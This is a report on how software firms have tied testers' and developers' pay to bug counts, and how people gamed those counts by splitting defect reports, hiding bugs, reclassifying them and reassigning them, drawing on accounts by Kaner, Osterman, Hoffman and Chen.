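# Paying testers and developers by bug count, and how the counts were gamed

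## What is counted, who is paid, and why firms tried it

Software firms employ testers to find bugs and developers to write and repair programs. Some firms have tied either group's pay, rank or reputation to bug counts, with a bonus for each bug reported or fixed, or a mark against whoever caused it. These arrangements are called bug-count incentives. They go back at least to the 1990s, and practitioners tell many stories of people who learned to change their counts without improving the software. Researchers use a form of the same incentive when they train language models to write tests and reward them for making code fail.

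In this report, a bug is a fault in a program, or behaviour that someone reports as a fault. The definition includes reported behaviour because firms cannot count the faults themselves. They can count only bug reports, which are entries in a tracking database, each meant to describe one bug. How many entries a given set of faults produces depends on decisions people make.

### The life of a bug report

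Suppose a tester prints a long web page, finds that the last sheet is blank, and reports the bug. *Bug Life Cycle*, from the open-source browser engine WebKit, describes how the project handles such a report. The steps are much the same in any project that uses Bugzilla, a common bug-tracking database.

The tester first has to decide whether the blank sheet is a bug and when to file it. In *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) reconstructed the histories of ten bugs at Microsoft from records and interviews, then surveyed 110 employees there. One tester had filed a report although she suspected a false alarm. In another case, the team resolved the bug before anyone had created its record. Respondents said people had discussed about 9% of bugs for a week or more before filing them. These were all part of ordinary work, and there was no sign that anyone was trying to earn a bonus.

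The tester then has to decide how many reports to file. If the sheet is also blank when the tester saves the page as a file, that could be one problem or two. Defect splitting is filing one problem as several reports to raise the count. An honest tester can also file several reports for one problem by accident, because one fault may have symptoms that look unrelated.

The reporter also picks a type for the entry, such as bug, improvement or documentation, and often picks the wrong one. For *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), researchers read 11,295 entries labelled as bugs and found that in the median project 42.3% of them were something else. An earlier check of 7,401 entries, which *Bug or Not?* (2017) summarises, found that a third of those labelled as bugs were not bugs. One cause, according to a finding cited in *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*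 (2020), is that Bugzilla set the type to "bug" by default and users left it there. A raw count can therefore be off by a third or more even when no pay depends on it.

Then someone performs triage, the decision on what to do with the report. Triage either keeps the report open or closes it with a resolution, a label that gives the reason. Mozilla's *Bug Statuses* defines the usual ones:

- Fixed: developers have added a repair to the source code and tested it.
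- Duplicate: another report already describes the problem.
- Invalid: the behaviour is not a bug. Microsoft's databases have a related label, "by design", for behaviour that the developers intended.
- Works for me: nobody can reproduce the problem, or it has since gone away.
- Won't fix: the bug is real and will stay.
- Incomplete: the report is too vague to act on.

Several of these are closer to rulings than to facts about the bug. WebKit, for example, closes a report as a duplicate if it has the same cause as an earlier one. Mozilla does so only if the problems are exactly the same. If two reports share a root cause but are ultimately different problems, Mozilla keeps both open and links them. One fault with two symptoms therefore counts once in WebKit and twice in Mozilla. The rule can affect a large part of the total. *GitBugs* (2025), a collection of more than 150,000 bug reports, puts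 the duplicate rate above 25% for both the code editor VS Code and the mail program Thunderbird.

Reports marked "invalid" are also hard to interpret. *IssueLighter* (2026) cites a manual analysis of more than 600 invalid reports, in which the main causes were testing errors, misunderstood features and faults in outside libraries. A tester who files many invalid reports may be padding the count or may just be working on a confusing product.

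It also matters who decides whether a report is valid, and how carefully. In WebKit, a developer who receives a report and doubts that the problem is real may close it. Mozilla's older guide, *What to do and what not to do in Bugzilla*, reserves "won't fix" for the people in charge of a module and tells everyone else to leave doubtful reports alone. Language models have begun to do this work as well. In *TianoForge* (2026), a triage system for a firmware project, the model applies written criteria for invalid reports and classifies unclear cases as valid. That default is sensible for catching faults, but if testers were paid by bug count, it would also credit them for doubtful reports. Human triage can be quick. One Microsoft team that Aranda and Venolia followed spent a minute or less on most bugs.

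If the report survives, a developer repairs the fault and someone marks it fixed. The record often doesn't show clearly who deserves the credit. In the Microsoft survey, the person listed as a bug's owner was driving its resolution only 34% of the time, and had nothing to do with it in 11% of cases. A single repair sometimes cleared several earlier reports. One in ten respondents called the resolution on their own bug inaccurate, and one of the ten reconstructed cases was a bug closed as "won't fix" that should have been "by design". The survey's response rate was 7.3%, so the percentages are rough. The case histories are better evidence because researchers could check the record with the people involved. They found it wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases.

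The last step is the retest. The original reporter usually runs the repaired program and marks the bug as verified, or reopens it if the last sheet is still blank. Whoever keeps the count must also decide whether to count a reopened bug again. Mountain Goat Software's *4 Metrics to Support Project Estimates* advises against it.

### The kinds of scheme

Once a firm pays by the count, these decisions are worth money. Which of them matters most depends on what the firm pays for.

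A bonus for each bug found goes to the tester. In the simplest version, the firm pays for every report filed, so testers can earn more by splitting one bug into several reports or by reporting trivial bugs. A firm can instead pay only for reports accepted at triage, but then the tester's income depends on decisions by other people, some of whom wrote the code.

A developer paid per bug fixed earns the bonus when a report is marked "fixed". Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008) describes a company that paid the tester and the programmer ten dollars each for every bug found and fixed. A commenter on The Daily WTF, a website of stories about software mishaps, recalled an arrangement that set testers against developers. Testers drew a premium for each defect from the project's fixed pot of money, and developers kept whatever was left. The commenter thought it had worked, but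 an anonymous recollection is weak evidence.

Ranking compares testers by bug count without paying a set amount for each bug. Kaner and Bond (2004), in *Software Engineering Metrics*, report that some companies gave bug counts heavy weight in decisions on testers' raises and promotions. A tester's standing then depends on how many bugs colleagues file, which gives testers no reason to help each other.

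Under penalty schemes, developers with many bugs lose money or face criticism in front of colleagues. Another Daily WTF commenter described bonuses that depended on keeping the number of bugs in code sent for testing below a set figure. *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem* (2025) describes a recent case in which individual bonuses were tied to the number of high-priority bugs. That rule gives staff a reason to dispute a bug's priority as well as its other labels.

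Under a release target, the firm agrees to ship only when the number of serious open bugs is low enough, and nobody is paid per bug. Kaner and Bond describe this as a key release criterion. A team that wants to ship then has a reason to close reports, and closing a report lowers the count equally whether or not anyone has fixed the bug.

Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, described a variation he tried on himself in *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009). For each bug he fixed in his own code, he paid the tester who had found it. He realized he could save money by closing reports as invalid or "won't fix", but the tester could see the resolution and would reopen a report closed on a pretext. He also paid more for better bugs, to discourage trivial ones. Chen paid only a few dozen rewards on a small project, so the experiment is weak evidence of how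 the scheme would work in a department of hundreds. It does show a useful check, though, because the tester would lose money if Chen mislabeled a report and so had a reason to challenge him. When the tester and developer both earn ten dollars from the same bug, neither has a reason to object to it.

The popular name for that problem comes from a 1995 instalment of *Dilbert*, Scott Adams's comic strip satirising office life. The boss announces a ten-dollar bonus per bug, and an engineer called Wally says that he is off to write himself a minivan. The joke is that the people paid to fix bugs can also create them. In December 1998 a mailing-list member signing as blair retold the strip from memory as a comment on a colleague's story about bug bonuses, and Chen used the minivan line as shorthand in 2009. The strip is not evidence that anybody did this, and neither is a tale that a Daily WTF commenter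 quoted from Adams's book *The Dilbert Principle*. In that tale, an employee earns $1,700 in the first week of a scheme paying $20 a bug, which would be 85 bugs. The quoted passage does not name the company.

### The case for counting

Managers had respectable reasons for adopting these schemes. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones (2012) writes that finding and fixing bugs has been the major cost of large software applications since the industry began, and complains that the industry lacks solid data on this work. A firm that wants to control the cost has to start by counting something, and its tracking database already contains bug counts.

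The argument is even stronger for testers. Cem Kaner, a tester and lawyer who opposed the practice, stated it fairly in Software Testing & Quality Engineering (1999). He accepted that a test group's main function is to find bugs and that a tester's main product is the bug report. If so, comparing testers by their reports seems as natural as comparing salespeople by their sales. Leading textbooks included such measures. Grady and Caswell's book on company-wide metrics listed "average reported defects per working day", and Fenton and Pfleeger defined "tester efficiency" as the number of faults found per thousand lines of code.

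Another argument for paying by bug count is that it is fairer, because without a number, a bonus depends on a manager's impression. One Daily WTF commenter preferred even the ten-dollar scheme to a general reward for hard work, because it gave people a specific objective to work towards and did not depend on making the manager like them.

Advocates could also cite results. According to O'Reilly's *The Bottom Line on Measurement*, Capers Jones reported in the early 1990s that organisations with full measurement programmes had often improved quality by about 40% a year for four or five years running, at a cost of 4 to 5% of the software budget. Measurement may not have caused the improvement, since firms that measure everything probably differ from other firms in many ways. The figure also concerns whole programmes, so it cannot show that paying individuals by the bug does any good. Kaner,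 by contrast, wrote in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Software Testers* (2006) that most people he knew in the field had worked under a formal measurement programme and considered it a failure, though his acquaintances are not a random sample.

The most quotable endorsement of counting bugs came from Tom DeMarco, a consultant whose 1982 book had helped to make software metrics popular. In a 1995 essay, which Kaner and Bond quote, he could think of only "one metric that is worth collecting now and forever: defect count". He was not endorsing bonuses based on that count, though a manager could easily read him that way. Kaner's column cites the same essay for the view that measurements of individuals should stay private. It also names Grady and Caswell among those who warned against measuring individuals except for their own benefit.

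DeMarco's enthusiasm cooled quickly. In June 1996 he and Timothy Lister wrote the foreword to Austin (1996), *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, a study of how measuring people's work can make the work worse. They wrote that they had thought of such damage as a rare anomaly, but the book had persuaded them that it was the rule. In IEEE Software (2009) DeMarco reconsidered his 1982 book. He concluded that its advice had not been right at the time and was no longer relevant, and that he no longer thought metrics were essential to successful software development. The article never mentions defect counts, so it doesn't explicitly retract his 1995 remark, but it is hard to see how a metric could be worth collecting for ever if a project can succeed without any.

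### What the number stands for

A firm that pays for bug reports wants good testing or reliable software. It can't measure either directly, so it counts bug reports as a surrogate measure. Construct validity is the question of whether a number measures what people say it measures. Psychologists routinely ask this about intelligence tests, but people in software rarely did. Kaner and Bond searched the main index of computing literature for "construct validity" in June 2004 and found it in 109 references, many of them passing mentions.

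Firms used bug counts partly because the counts seemed valid without being checked. An industry standard for software metrics, IEEE 1061, presumed that "direct" measures were valid, and Fenton and Pfleeger listed the number of defects discovered during testing as an example of one. This number does directly measure how many defects were found, but Kaner and Bond complain that hardly anyone uses it for that. They had seen companies use it to judge a tester's skill, a programmer's diligence, a product's readiness for release and even, in lawsuits, a developer's negligence.

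They show how loose the link can be by imagining a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the front. The rule is clear and anyone can apply it, but the grades have no systematic relation to how well the students have done in the course.

They then test the bug count as a measure of testers. If it works the way length does, double the count should mean double the quality, but few managers would say that a tester with 100 bugs is twice as good as one with 50. A weaker claim is that equal differences in the count mean equal differences in quality. A tester with 1,000 bugs would then be better than one with 950 by as much as a tester with 51 is better than one with a single bug, which is no more plausible. If both claims fail, the count can at most rank testers.

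An annual ranking by bug count can put testers in the wrong order, because a tester may work carefully through a part of the program that has no bugs and file nothing. Kaner and Bond's list of what makes a good tester also includes courage in reporting unwelcome findings and credibility with the people who read the reports. The count doesn't measure either of these, or any help the tester gives to colleagues.

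The release target has a similar gap. Users care about how many bugs they will run into, how often, and how much trouble the bugs will cause, and a low number of open reports is weak evidence about any of these. Ten open bugs in a feature nobody uses may do less harm than one on the opening screen.

Bug counts still have uses. The first one Kaner and Bond list is a programmer logging private mistakes to find patterns in them, who needs only a rough number and has no reason to fake it. They argue that validating a measure matters more as the stakes rise, and that once a measure counts for something, people's effort will drift towards it more if it is only loosely linked to the quality it is meant to reflect. Tying bonuses and promotions to bug counts raises the stakes about as far as an employer can, even though the counts are only loosely linked to good testing.

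## Reports of testers rewarded for finding bugs

Most of the evidence about testers rewarded for finding bugs comes from people who managed them or worked beside them. These writers describe far more effects they expected than effects they saw, and they don't always distinguish between the two.

### Two good testers with low counts

Kaner's column in Software Testing & Quality Engineering includes two cases from his own projects. In the first, management was too eager to ship an unreliable product, so Kaner assigned an especially talented tester to look for showstoppers, which are bugs serious enough to block a release. This tester filed as few as four bugs a month, while the other eleven each filed perhaps 25 to 150, so a ranking by bug count would have put him last. The group held the product for six months past its planned ship date by finding at least one showstopper every week. In most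 weeks he found one of them, and it was often the only one.

In the second case, a team was preparing a new version of a popular product and worried about its graphic filters, because bugs there would have flooded the company with support calls. The two testers assigned to the filters found surprisingly few bugs, so Kaner asked a senior tester who knew the subject to check both the filters and the testing. In five weeks the senior tester found about five bugs and reported that the first two testers had done good work. Partly because of that reassurance, the team shipped a day early. The product sold a huge number of copies and drew few complaints.

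Nobody in Kaner's stories was gaming the bug count, and he doesn't say that anyone's pay depended on it. The count could still have led a manager to misjudge good testers. Kaner chose the cases to make that point, so they can't show how often it happens, and many testers with low counts may simply be bad at the job. Kaner could tell the difference because he had assigned the work himself, but a manager looking only at the tracking database could not have.

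### Side effects, expected and observed

Kaner then lists what "can and probably will go wrong" once a firm judges individuals by their bug reports. These are predictions, though Kaner had experience running test groups.

Some of the effects occur even when testers are honest. Time spent on anything other than finding bugs lowers a tester's count, so the measure penalises testers who coach a colleague, build a tool for the group or write down their test cases. It also favours superficial tests, which are quick to create, over a slow search for an important, hard-to-find bug.

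Assignments also affect a tester's bug count. Exploratory testing, in which testers design tests as they learn about the program, often finds more bugs than regression testing, which repeats tests that the program has already passed. A manager can therefore make a tester look good or bad by choosing the task. Kaner expects testers to see assignments as unfair once raises depend on the count. The trade site Game Developer argues that colleagues affect the count too, because a talented developer leaves so few bugs that a skilled tester and a novice will have similar counts.

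Adjusting each tester's count for the state of the code would not easily correct for this. Very buggy code gives testers more to report but, as Bolton points out in *Issues about Metrics about Bugs* (2009), it also slows them down. Some bugs block access to the parts they need to test, and every batch of repairs means another version to install and check, which leaves less time to look for bugs.

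Kaner expects that a tester under pressure to find more bugs will find them, but that the extra ones may be minor, similar to bugs already on file, or quibbles about the design. Kaner also expects developers to anticipate this and wonder whether a tester believes in a report or is padding the count. That suspicion would also hurt testers who don't pad their counts. Legaspi (2026), in *Incentivizing Testers to Find Bugs is Counterproductive*, similarly expects rewarded testers to look where trivial bugs are plentiful and to get into too many debates over what is a bug, but gives no example of a team where this happened.

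In *It's Not About the Bugs*, Robinson reports directly observing a team whose testers earned rewards solely for the number of bugs they found. When they noticed a possible ambiguity in the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do, they kept quiet until the developers had delivered the code, then filed large numbers of bugs. The testers collected their rewards, but the late repairs hurt the project.

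Robinson also knew of a similar project where the testers worked to prevent bugs instead. They pointed out ambiguities in the specification, reviewed code and worked closely with the developers, so the official test phase turned up very few bugs. Management concluded from the low count that the developers must have done a great job, and gave them a big bonus but gave the testers nothing. Robinson asks how many of the testers would have bothered with prevention on the next project, but he doesn't report what they did.

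The two stories fit together perhaps suspiciously well, and he names neither company. Still, the gaming described in the first would be hard to detect in a bug database. The testers raised their count only by choosing when to report, so each report could have been accurate and about a real fault.

A quota could produce a similar delay. In Microsoft's *assessing tester performance*, a tester explained in 2009 how to handle an imaginary weekly quota by finding out the expected number, reporting two or three more, and saving any surplus for a lean week. This was a prediction, but Douglas Hoffman, who presented material on the misuse of metrics to a workshop of testers in 1999, described actual cases of concealment. His accounts have the usual weaknesses of case reports.

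### One dialog box, two reports

*Larry's rules of software engineering #2*, a blog post by Microsoft developer Larry Osterman, gives the most detailed account of how a bug count changes a tester's daily work. He imagines a program that opens a small window with the prompt "Plsae enter you password" and a password box that is out of line with the text.

Without a count to worry about, Osterman writes, most testers would file one report, called something like "Multiple errors in password dialog box", and mention both problems in it. A tester whose review depends on the count files one report for the spelling and another for the alignment. (The prompt also has "you" for "your", so a keener tester could get a third report out of it.)

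This is defect splitting, and a rule against it would be difficult to write because some splitting is good practice, and a tester who splits reports for money can claim to be doing it for clarity. Osterman says that even a tester with no incentive might file a separate report about the window leaving too little room for translated text, because that problem belongs to a different category.

The harm in this example is slight, and Osterman calls it a "total and complete nit" because closing two reports takes him hardly more work than closing one. The harm grows when a problem recurs throughout a program. In DevelopSense's *Best Bug… or Bugs?*, Michael Bolton describes testing OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, at a testing conference in 2009. He found that practically all of its input fields handled bad input poorly, so he could have filed one report or hundreds. After seeing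 more than a dozen instances, he stopped recording them and filed a single report about the general pattern.

Bolton admits that he would have found it hard to resist filing the easy extra reports if someone had been judging him by the count. The main loss would have been his own time, since every field he wrote up would have delayed tests of the scheduling, the workflows or the integrity of the database. He had seen similar reports become steadily less valuable while managing a product whose code came from an outside firm. Once his team recognised a pattern of failure, it stopped collecting examples and told the firm to check the whole product for that kind of problem.

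### Counting only fixed bugs

Managers can anticipate some of this. Osterman imagines two managers designing a scheme. One proposes rating testers by the number of bugs they submit, and the other objects that testers could file dozens of bogus ones. They agree to count only the bugs that developers resolve as "fixed", so a report closed as "won't fix", "by design" or "not reproducible" does not count towards the tester's rating.

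The rule doesn't prevent splitting, because a developer will fix both the spelling and the alignment. It does remove the reward for a bogus report, as long as the tester accepts the developer's verdict. Osterman's second example, also set at Microsoft, describes what happens when the tester rejects that verdict.

A tester logs on as an administrator, creates a file and notices that Windows lists its owner as the administrators group instead of the tester. The tester reports this as a bug, and Osterman closes it as "by design", explaining that Windows treats administrators as interchangeable so that any of them can change who has access to the file. He writes that the discussion would normally end there.

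But the tester now loses a point for a bug marked "by design", so he or she demands to see where Osterman's specification describes the behaviour. It doesn't, because the behaviour belongs to the operating system. The tester then reports a new bug against the specification because it omits the behaviour. Osterman can either document the inner workings of Windows security in his own specification or chase the person responsible for the Windows documentation. He concedes that the documentation might improve, but neither job brings his product closer to shipping.

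The managers wanted fewer bogus reports, so they gave testers credit only for those that developers fixed. This led to arguments about resolutions, because testers now had a financial reason to contest every unfavourable one. Testers who get credit for every report they file have no such reason to care how a developer closes it. Under the fixed-only rule, if a developer gives in and amends the specification, the report counts as "fixed" and earns the tester credit that it otherwise would not have.

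Osterman wrote these exchanges as illustrations and doesn't claim to quote a real tester. He does state as fact that testers under such a rule go after trivial bugs and become "very combative" when a developer resolves a report as anything but "fixed". This is the general impression of a developer who received such bug reports.

Raymond Chen's experiment at Microsoft depended on testers being able to challenge how a bug was resolved, and that power isn't bad in itself. But a tester who is paid when a bug is marked "fixed" gains by challenging a "by design" resolution even when it is correct. Chen mentions no such disputes. If the firm also counts bugs against developers, they have an equal reason to refuse to change the resolution. Joel on Software's *The Econ 101 Management Method* (2006) predicts that a bonus for the developer with the fewest bugs would turn every report into a big argument.

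Paying testers only for bugs that get fixed would be odd even if it caused no arguments. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues studied bug reports for two versions of Windows and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if the reporter had a better reputation, and if the people handling them were on the same team and worked near each other. Reputation may partly reflect skill, since good testers probably write better reports. But a tester in a distant office would earn less for reasons unrelated to testing.

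Specialist testers might do badly as a group under a rule that counts only fixed bugs. Mäntylä, Itkonen and Iivonen, in *Who Tested My Software?*, examined three software companies where salespeople, managers and developers also reported bugs. Bugs reported by developers had the highest fix rates, and those reported by specialist testers had the lowest. This may not reflect poor testing, since a developer may report mainly bugs that somebody is about to repair, whereas a specialist's job includes looking for obscure ones. A fixed-only rule would still deny specialists credit for that work.

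### Weighting bugs by severity

Another remedy is to give serious bugs more points. Osterman and some fellow developers at Microsoft discussed the idea over lunch, comparing a tester who spends two weeks finding four buffer overflows with one who finds 20 trivial bugs in the same time. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which can let an attacker take control of the machine. The first tester is probably worth more to the team, and would score higher if each overflow earned more than five times as many points as a trivial bug.

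The tester in Kaner's account who hunted for showstoppers would need a far larger weight, with each of his four counting as about 38 ordinary bugs, to match a colleague who filed 150 ordinary bugs in a month. Weighting would not have helped the tester who checked the graphic filters, because much of his value lay in telling the team that there was little left to find.

Large weights also make the severity label more valuable. At 38 to one, a tester who got one ordinary bug relabelled as a showstopper would gain more than some of Kaner's testers earned in a month. Alan Ludwig, one of the developers at Osterman's lunch, objected that the severity field often doesn't mean much, partly because it is hard to compare two bugs. The tester often fills in the field, which invites abuse.

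The evidence supports him on the first point. In Bugzilla, the person who files a bug also chooses its severity. *On the unreliability of bug severity data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier finding that this label stays unchanged in more than 90% of cases. Tian and colleagues compared the labels within groups of duplicate reports from three open-source projects, OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. Reports of the same bug should have the same severity, but in up to 51% of the groups they didn't. The researchers excluded reports marked "normal", because some people choose that label without thinking. They also checked 437 groups by hand and found that about 95% contained genuine duplicates.

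These reporters had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so most of the disagreement is probably honest. Open-source projects accept reports from almost anyone, and professional testers with a written guide might agree more often. But a bonus would give testers a motive to exaggerate, on top of any honest disagreement that remained. Researchers have simulated the overstating of priorities as a game.

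In *Performance Appraisal of Software Testers*, Kanij, Grundy and Merkel (2014) propose an appraisal form with seven scales, two of which use bug counts. One adjusts the count for how hard the bugs were to find, and the other for how severe they were. The remaining scales cover the clarity of bug reports, how easily a reader can reproduce the bugs, test planning, test execution and personal attributes. The form responds to Kaner's complaint about raw counts, but the researchers chose the weights from their own experience, and the appraiser has to decide what an average number of bugs would be for the project.

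The researchers planned to test the form by asking managers to rate a tester overall, then rate the same tester with the form, and compare the two scores. Only 14 people took part, and the feedback was that the exercise was too detailed and took too long. The researchers instead showed managers the form and asked for their opinions, which were generally favourable. The study is therefore evidence that some managers liked the idea of a weighted count, but not that the scores were right.

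Ludwig allowed that severity might work if someone other than the tester assessed every bug, though he noted that this doesn't always happen. Someone with no points at stake would have no reason to inflate the severity, and one person applying one standard would at least be consistent. But that person would have to understand every bug well enough to grade it, which would be difficult on a team that triages as quickly as the Microsoft one Aranda and Venolia followed.

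An impartial judge of bugs may also be hard to find inside a firm. Mäntylä and colleagues found that people overvalued bugs in their own products or projects when they were competing for resources. A manager who wants to ship has the opposite bias. Bolton argues that the person in charge of a product must decide what counts as a bug and which bugs are trivial enough to ship with, because these are partly business decisions. If those decisions also set testers' pay, their income depends on how much the business wants to release.

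### Judging testers without a count

When Kaner advised clients to stop counting bugs, they replied that they had to measure their staff somehow. He admitted in Software Testing & Quality Engineering that he had no easy solution. For managers who really needed a simple number, he jokingly suggested a random number generator, which would be fairer than a bug count and might be more accurate. A random number wouldn't reward good work, but nobody could game it and it wouldn't be biased against careful testers.

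Kaner's serious answer was to look at the work itself. In slides for a 2002 conference, he explains how he reads a tester's bug reports. First he checks whether the summary is short and the steps are clear. Then he follows the steps to see whether he can reproduce the bug, noting any point where he had to guess. Finally he asks what else a competent tester would have tried. For example, if a program fails on an extreme value, the report should say whether it also fails on ordinary ones.

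Kaner also visits the tester's desk each week to see the past week's best work and most interesting bugs, and to ask about the main risks in the area under test. He interviews people who depend on the tester, including programmers, technical support and documentation staff, and asks them specific questions, such as what they still had to do after the tester had finished. He samples several projects and kinds of work, and he doesn't judge someone who builds tools by the quality of their bug reports.

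This would have shown the value of both testers in his 1999 cases, but it takes a lot of time. If each weekly visit lasted an hour, a manager with twelve testers would spend a day and a half a week on visits. James Bach, another testing consultant, describes a similar routine in StickyMinds' *Testing Testers*. He gathers information every day, assesses each tester about once a week, and learns the most by testing the same thing alongside the tester. Even then he is often unsure. If two testers find the same two bugs and one takes half as long, he can't say who is better, because the slower one may have been more careful.

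Kanij and colleagues call Kaner's method plausible but point out that it depends on the reviewer's perception, needs a trained manager and is not supported by any research results. Kaner himself warned that ratings by colleagues easily become popularity contests, and that ratings by programmers can make testers timid. A tester who reports unwelcome bugs may be rated lower in the next round of interviews.

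He also meant these reviews for coaching and, when necessary, deciding whom to lay off, not for setting the size of raises. Bolton likewise wants his qualitative assessments to guide training instead of rewards. That may be wise, but it leaves managers without a way to divide a bonus fund. Robinson and Legaspi would evaluate or reward the team as a whole, which gives testers a reason to prevent bugs but doesn't help a manager tell a good tester from a poor one.

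James Whittaker wrote Microsoft's *measuring testers* during the company's annual reviews. He told managers not to count bugs, their severity, test cases or anything else concrete, and to discard leader boards of bug finders or at least keep them out of bonus decisions. Instead, they should ask how much a tester has improved the developers. He argued that removing a bug improves one version of a program, while a developer who understands why the bug arose will write fewer bugs afterward. He cited the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who said in 1996 that the real value of tests was in exposing weaknesses in the methods and skill of the people who wrote the code.

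Robinson's second team would have earned its bonus under this standard. But Whittaker doesn't explain how a manager would measure the improvement. Developers also get better through practice, better tools and advice from each other, and the change may take longer than a review period to appear. A tester who works with an excellent developer has little to improve. The obvious measure would be a fall in the number of bugs, but that is another bug count, and testers could make developers look better by reporting fewer. Kaner's showstopper hunter might also score badly again, because his main contribution was to stop a release, whether or not the developers learned anything.

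Few of these critics would discard bug counts entirely. The anthology *The Best Software Writing I* reprinted Osterman's *Larry's Rules of Software Engineering #2* with an introduction warning that testers and developers will game any metric within minutes. Osterman and his colleagues were milder, agreeing that bug counts were interesting but couldn't be the only metric. Ludwig wanted managers to ask what a number meant each time before judging anyone by it. Kaner's team had done this with the graphic filters. Worried by the low bug count, they had a third tester spend five weeks finding out whether the code was good or the testing was poor.

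## Reports of bugs hidden, delayed and planted

Testers who get credit for finding bugs have a reason to file more reports. Many firms also judge a project or its developers by how few bugs are open, which gives people a reason to suppress reports by leaving known bugs out of the database or entering them late.

Much of the evidence comes from Douglas Hoffman, a consultant who had studied and used software metrics for about 25 years. In *The Darker Side of Metrics* (2000), he wrote that every organisation he had watched use metrics for more than a few years had developed bizarre behaviour as a result. He thought most of the people involved meant well and were giving the answers managers had asked for.

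### Pocket lists

Hoffman's cases come from firms trying to decide whether a product was ready to release. One common method is to divide the number of bugs that testers find in a week by the number that developers fix. Suppose testers find 40 and developers fix 20. The ratio is two, and the backlog is growing. If the testers don't report 25 of the 40, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the project seems to be heading for release, although the program has the same number of bugs.

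Many developers and testers responded by keeping what Hoffman calls a pocket list, a private list of bugs outside the database. Developers did this because a reported bug made their code look bad and obliged them to deal with it. Some of the lists were harmless, since little is lost when a developer fixes a slip in his own code within the hour and doesn't report it. But some developers kept quiet about bugs that colleagues were likely to run into. Others reported a bug only after they had fixed it, so that their reports never made the ratio worse.

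Testers sometimes helped developers game the numbers. In one case they withheld reports to befriend developers who were under pressure to lower the open bug count. In another they waited to record a bug until the developer had a fix ready, which made repairs look quick. In these cases the two groups cooperated to mislead whoever read the numbers, although Kaner expected bug counts to make developers suspicious of testers.

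One manager publicly criticised people who had more than five bugs against their modules. From then on the project, which had 40 modules, never had more than 200 reported bugs and seldom had fewer. If no module had more than five, a total of 200 means that every module had exactly five. That is unlikely to happen by chance, so developers were presumably limiting the bugs they reported. Hoffman changed details to disguise the firms, and the pattern is so neat that he may also have tidied the figures. He doesn't say how many bugs were on the private lists.

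A developer can also lower a personal count by reassigning bugs to other people. In Microsoft's *If you measure something, people will change their behavior* (2010), Raymond Chen passes on a friend's story about a project where an automated process gathered the bug statistics at four every morning. The friend fixed a few bugs late one night and reran the query, expecting a lower number, but it had gone up. A colleague who was also working late had been reassigning bugs to other people, each with a comment suggesting that the fault was in the other person's module. This worked better with people who already had so many bugs that they might not notice one more. The project's total stayed the same, but managers who looked at the individual figures might even have praised the colleague for keeping up with the work.

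Teams can underreport bugs even without a bonus or a public reprimand. In InfoQ's *The Original Sin of Software Metrics*, the development manager Chen Ping recalls proposing two reports for one technical issue, one to fix it and one to add logging that would make it easier to diagnose next time. A more senior manager objected that the logging was an enhancement and shouldn't count as a defect, and the other managers agreed. A few days earlier, someone still more senior had emailed to ask why the number of defects was so high, without asking anyone to reduce it.

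The objection had some merit, since new logging does add something to a program, and this makes such relabelling hard to police. But she admits she later played along to make the numbers more pleasant. For a metric that tracked server defects reported by customers, the usual tricks were to lower the severity, combine several defects into one, or argue that a defect was really an enhancement. A commenter on The Daily WTF likewise warned that if a bonus depends on the number of support tickets, people will cram several problems into one ticket. This is the reverse of defect splitting, and it also leaves a developer with a muddled report.

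### New rules and new evasions

Managers noticed some of these tricks and changed the rules. According to Hoffman, staff first tried to reduce the count by deferring bugs to a later release, so management required them to justify each deferral in person.

Staff then closed 25 reports as duplicates of one new report, which referred the reader back to the 25 for a description of the problem. The bugs had only their subsystem in common. After management began to review all duplicates, staff closed bugs in bulk as "no fix intended" instead. Management then required a review of every reclassification, and reports piled up in a category for bugs waiting for someone to take them on. The statistics left that category out, so a bug could stay there until somebody was ready to resolve it.

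Hoffman also mentions an organisation that counted bugs only after screening and assignment. A dozen bugs there had gone unresolved for more than four weeks, and staff assigned them to a developer named "Unassigned", which took them out of the count.

Each new rule took up managers' time and made the database less useful. Deferring a bug at least leaves a record of the fault for the next team. Some firms banned deferral altogether because they thought a new project shouldn't start with old bugs counted against it. Since they also refused to release a product with known bugs, staff closed the remaining ones as "not a defect" or "no fix" and re-entered them during the next project if anyone remembered.

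Developers at one firm wanted testers to stop counting failures caused by bugs that nobody was going to fix, but management wouldn't let the testers run fewer tests. As a compromise, the testers changed each of these tests' expected result from the correct one to the wrong one the program produced, so the test passed. If anyone later fixed the bug, the test would fail.

Many teams hold a week in which developers compete for prizes for fixing the most bugs or the oldest ones. According to Chen, in *Bring on the Lab Rats*, some developers who knew that a contest was coming prepared fixes in advance and held them back until it began. Management responded by also counting fixes from the week before, which he says removed the advantage. A developer who finished a fix ten days before the contest could presumably still gain by waiting a few days, but Chen doesn't mention anyone doing so.

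The managers in Chen's account manipulated the database too. They might reclassify bugs they didn't care about as specification issues, so they no longer counted as bugs, and falsely mark important bugs as low priority, because developers enjoyed fixing things that seemed to be against the rules. This may well have got the right bugs fixed, but anyone who used the priority field for another purpose that week would have been misled.

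### Keeping to the curve

During a project, testers typically find a few bugs while they are getting started, then many, then fewer and fewer. A graph of the weekly numbers is called a bug curve, and some managers use it to predict when testing will end. Kaner and Bond discuss a version that Erik Simmons reported using successfully at Intel. He fitted a Weibull distribution, whose curve can rise to a single peak and then tail off, to the dates of medium and serious bug reports. He used one of its two parameters, the characteristic life, to estimate how long the whole test phase would last.

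The mathematics assumes, among other things, that developers repair each bug instantly without creating new ones, and that all bugs are equally easy to run into. Simmons acknowledged that real projects often violate these assumptions, but said the method usually gave good results anyway. Kaner and Bond replied that the assumptions are blatantly wrong and that many different causes can produce a curve of this shape, including people adjusting their work to match the curve they know is expected. They did not accuse anyone at Intel of this.

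By their account, testers are under pressure early on to find a lot of bugs, because an early peak implies an early finish. They run every test they have, even on features they know are broken, and chase variations of bugs they have already found. They put off building tools and writing test documentation. Later, when the easy bugs are gone, they have little to help them find the harder ones, and the discovery rate falls as the model predicted.

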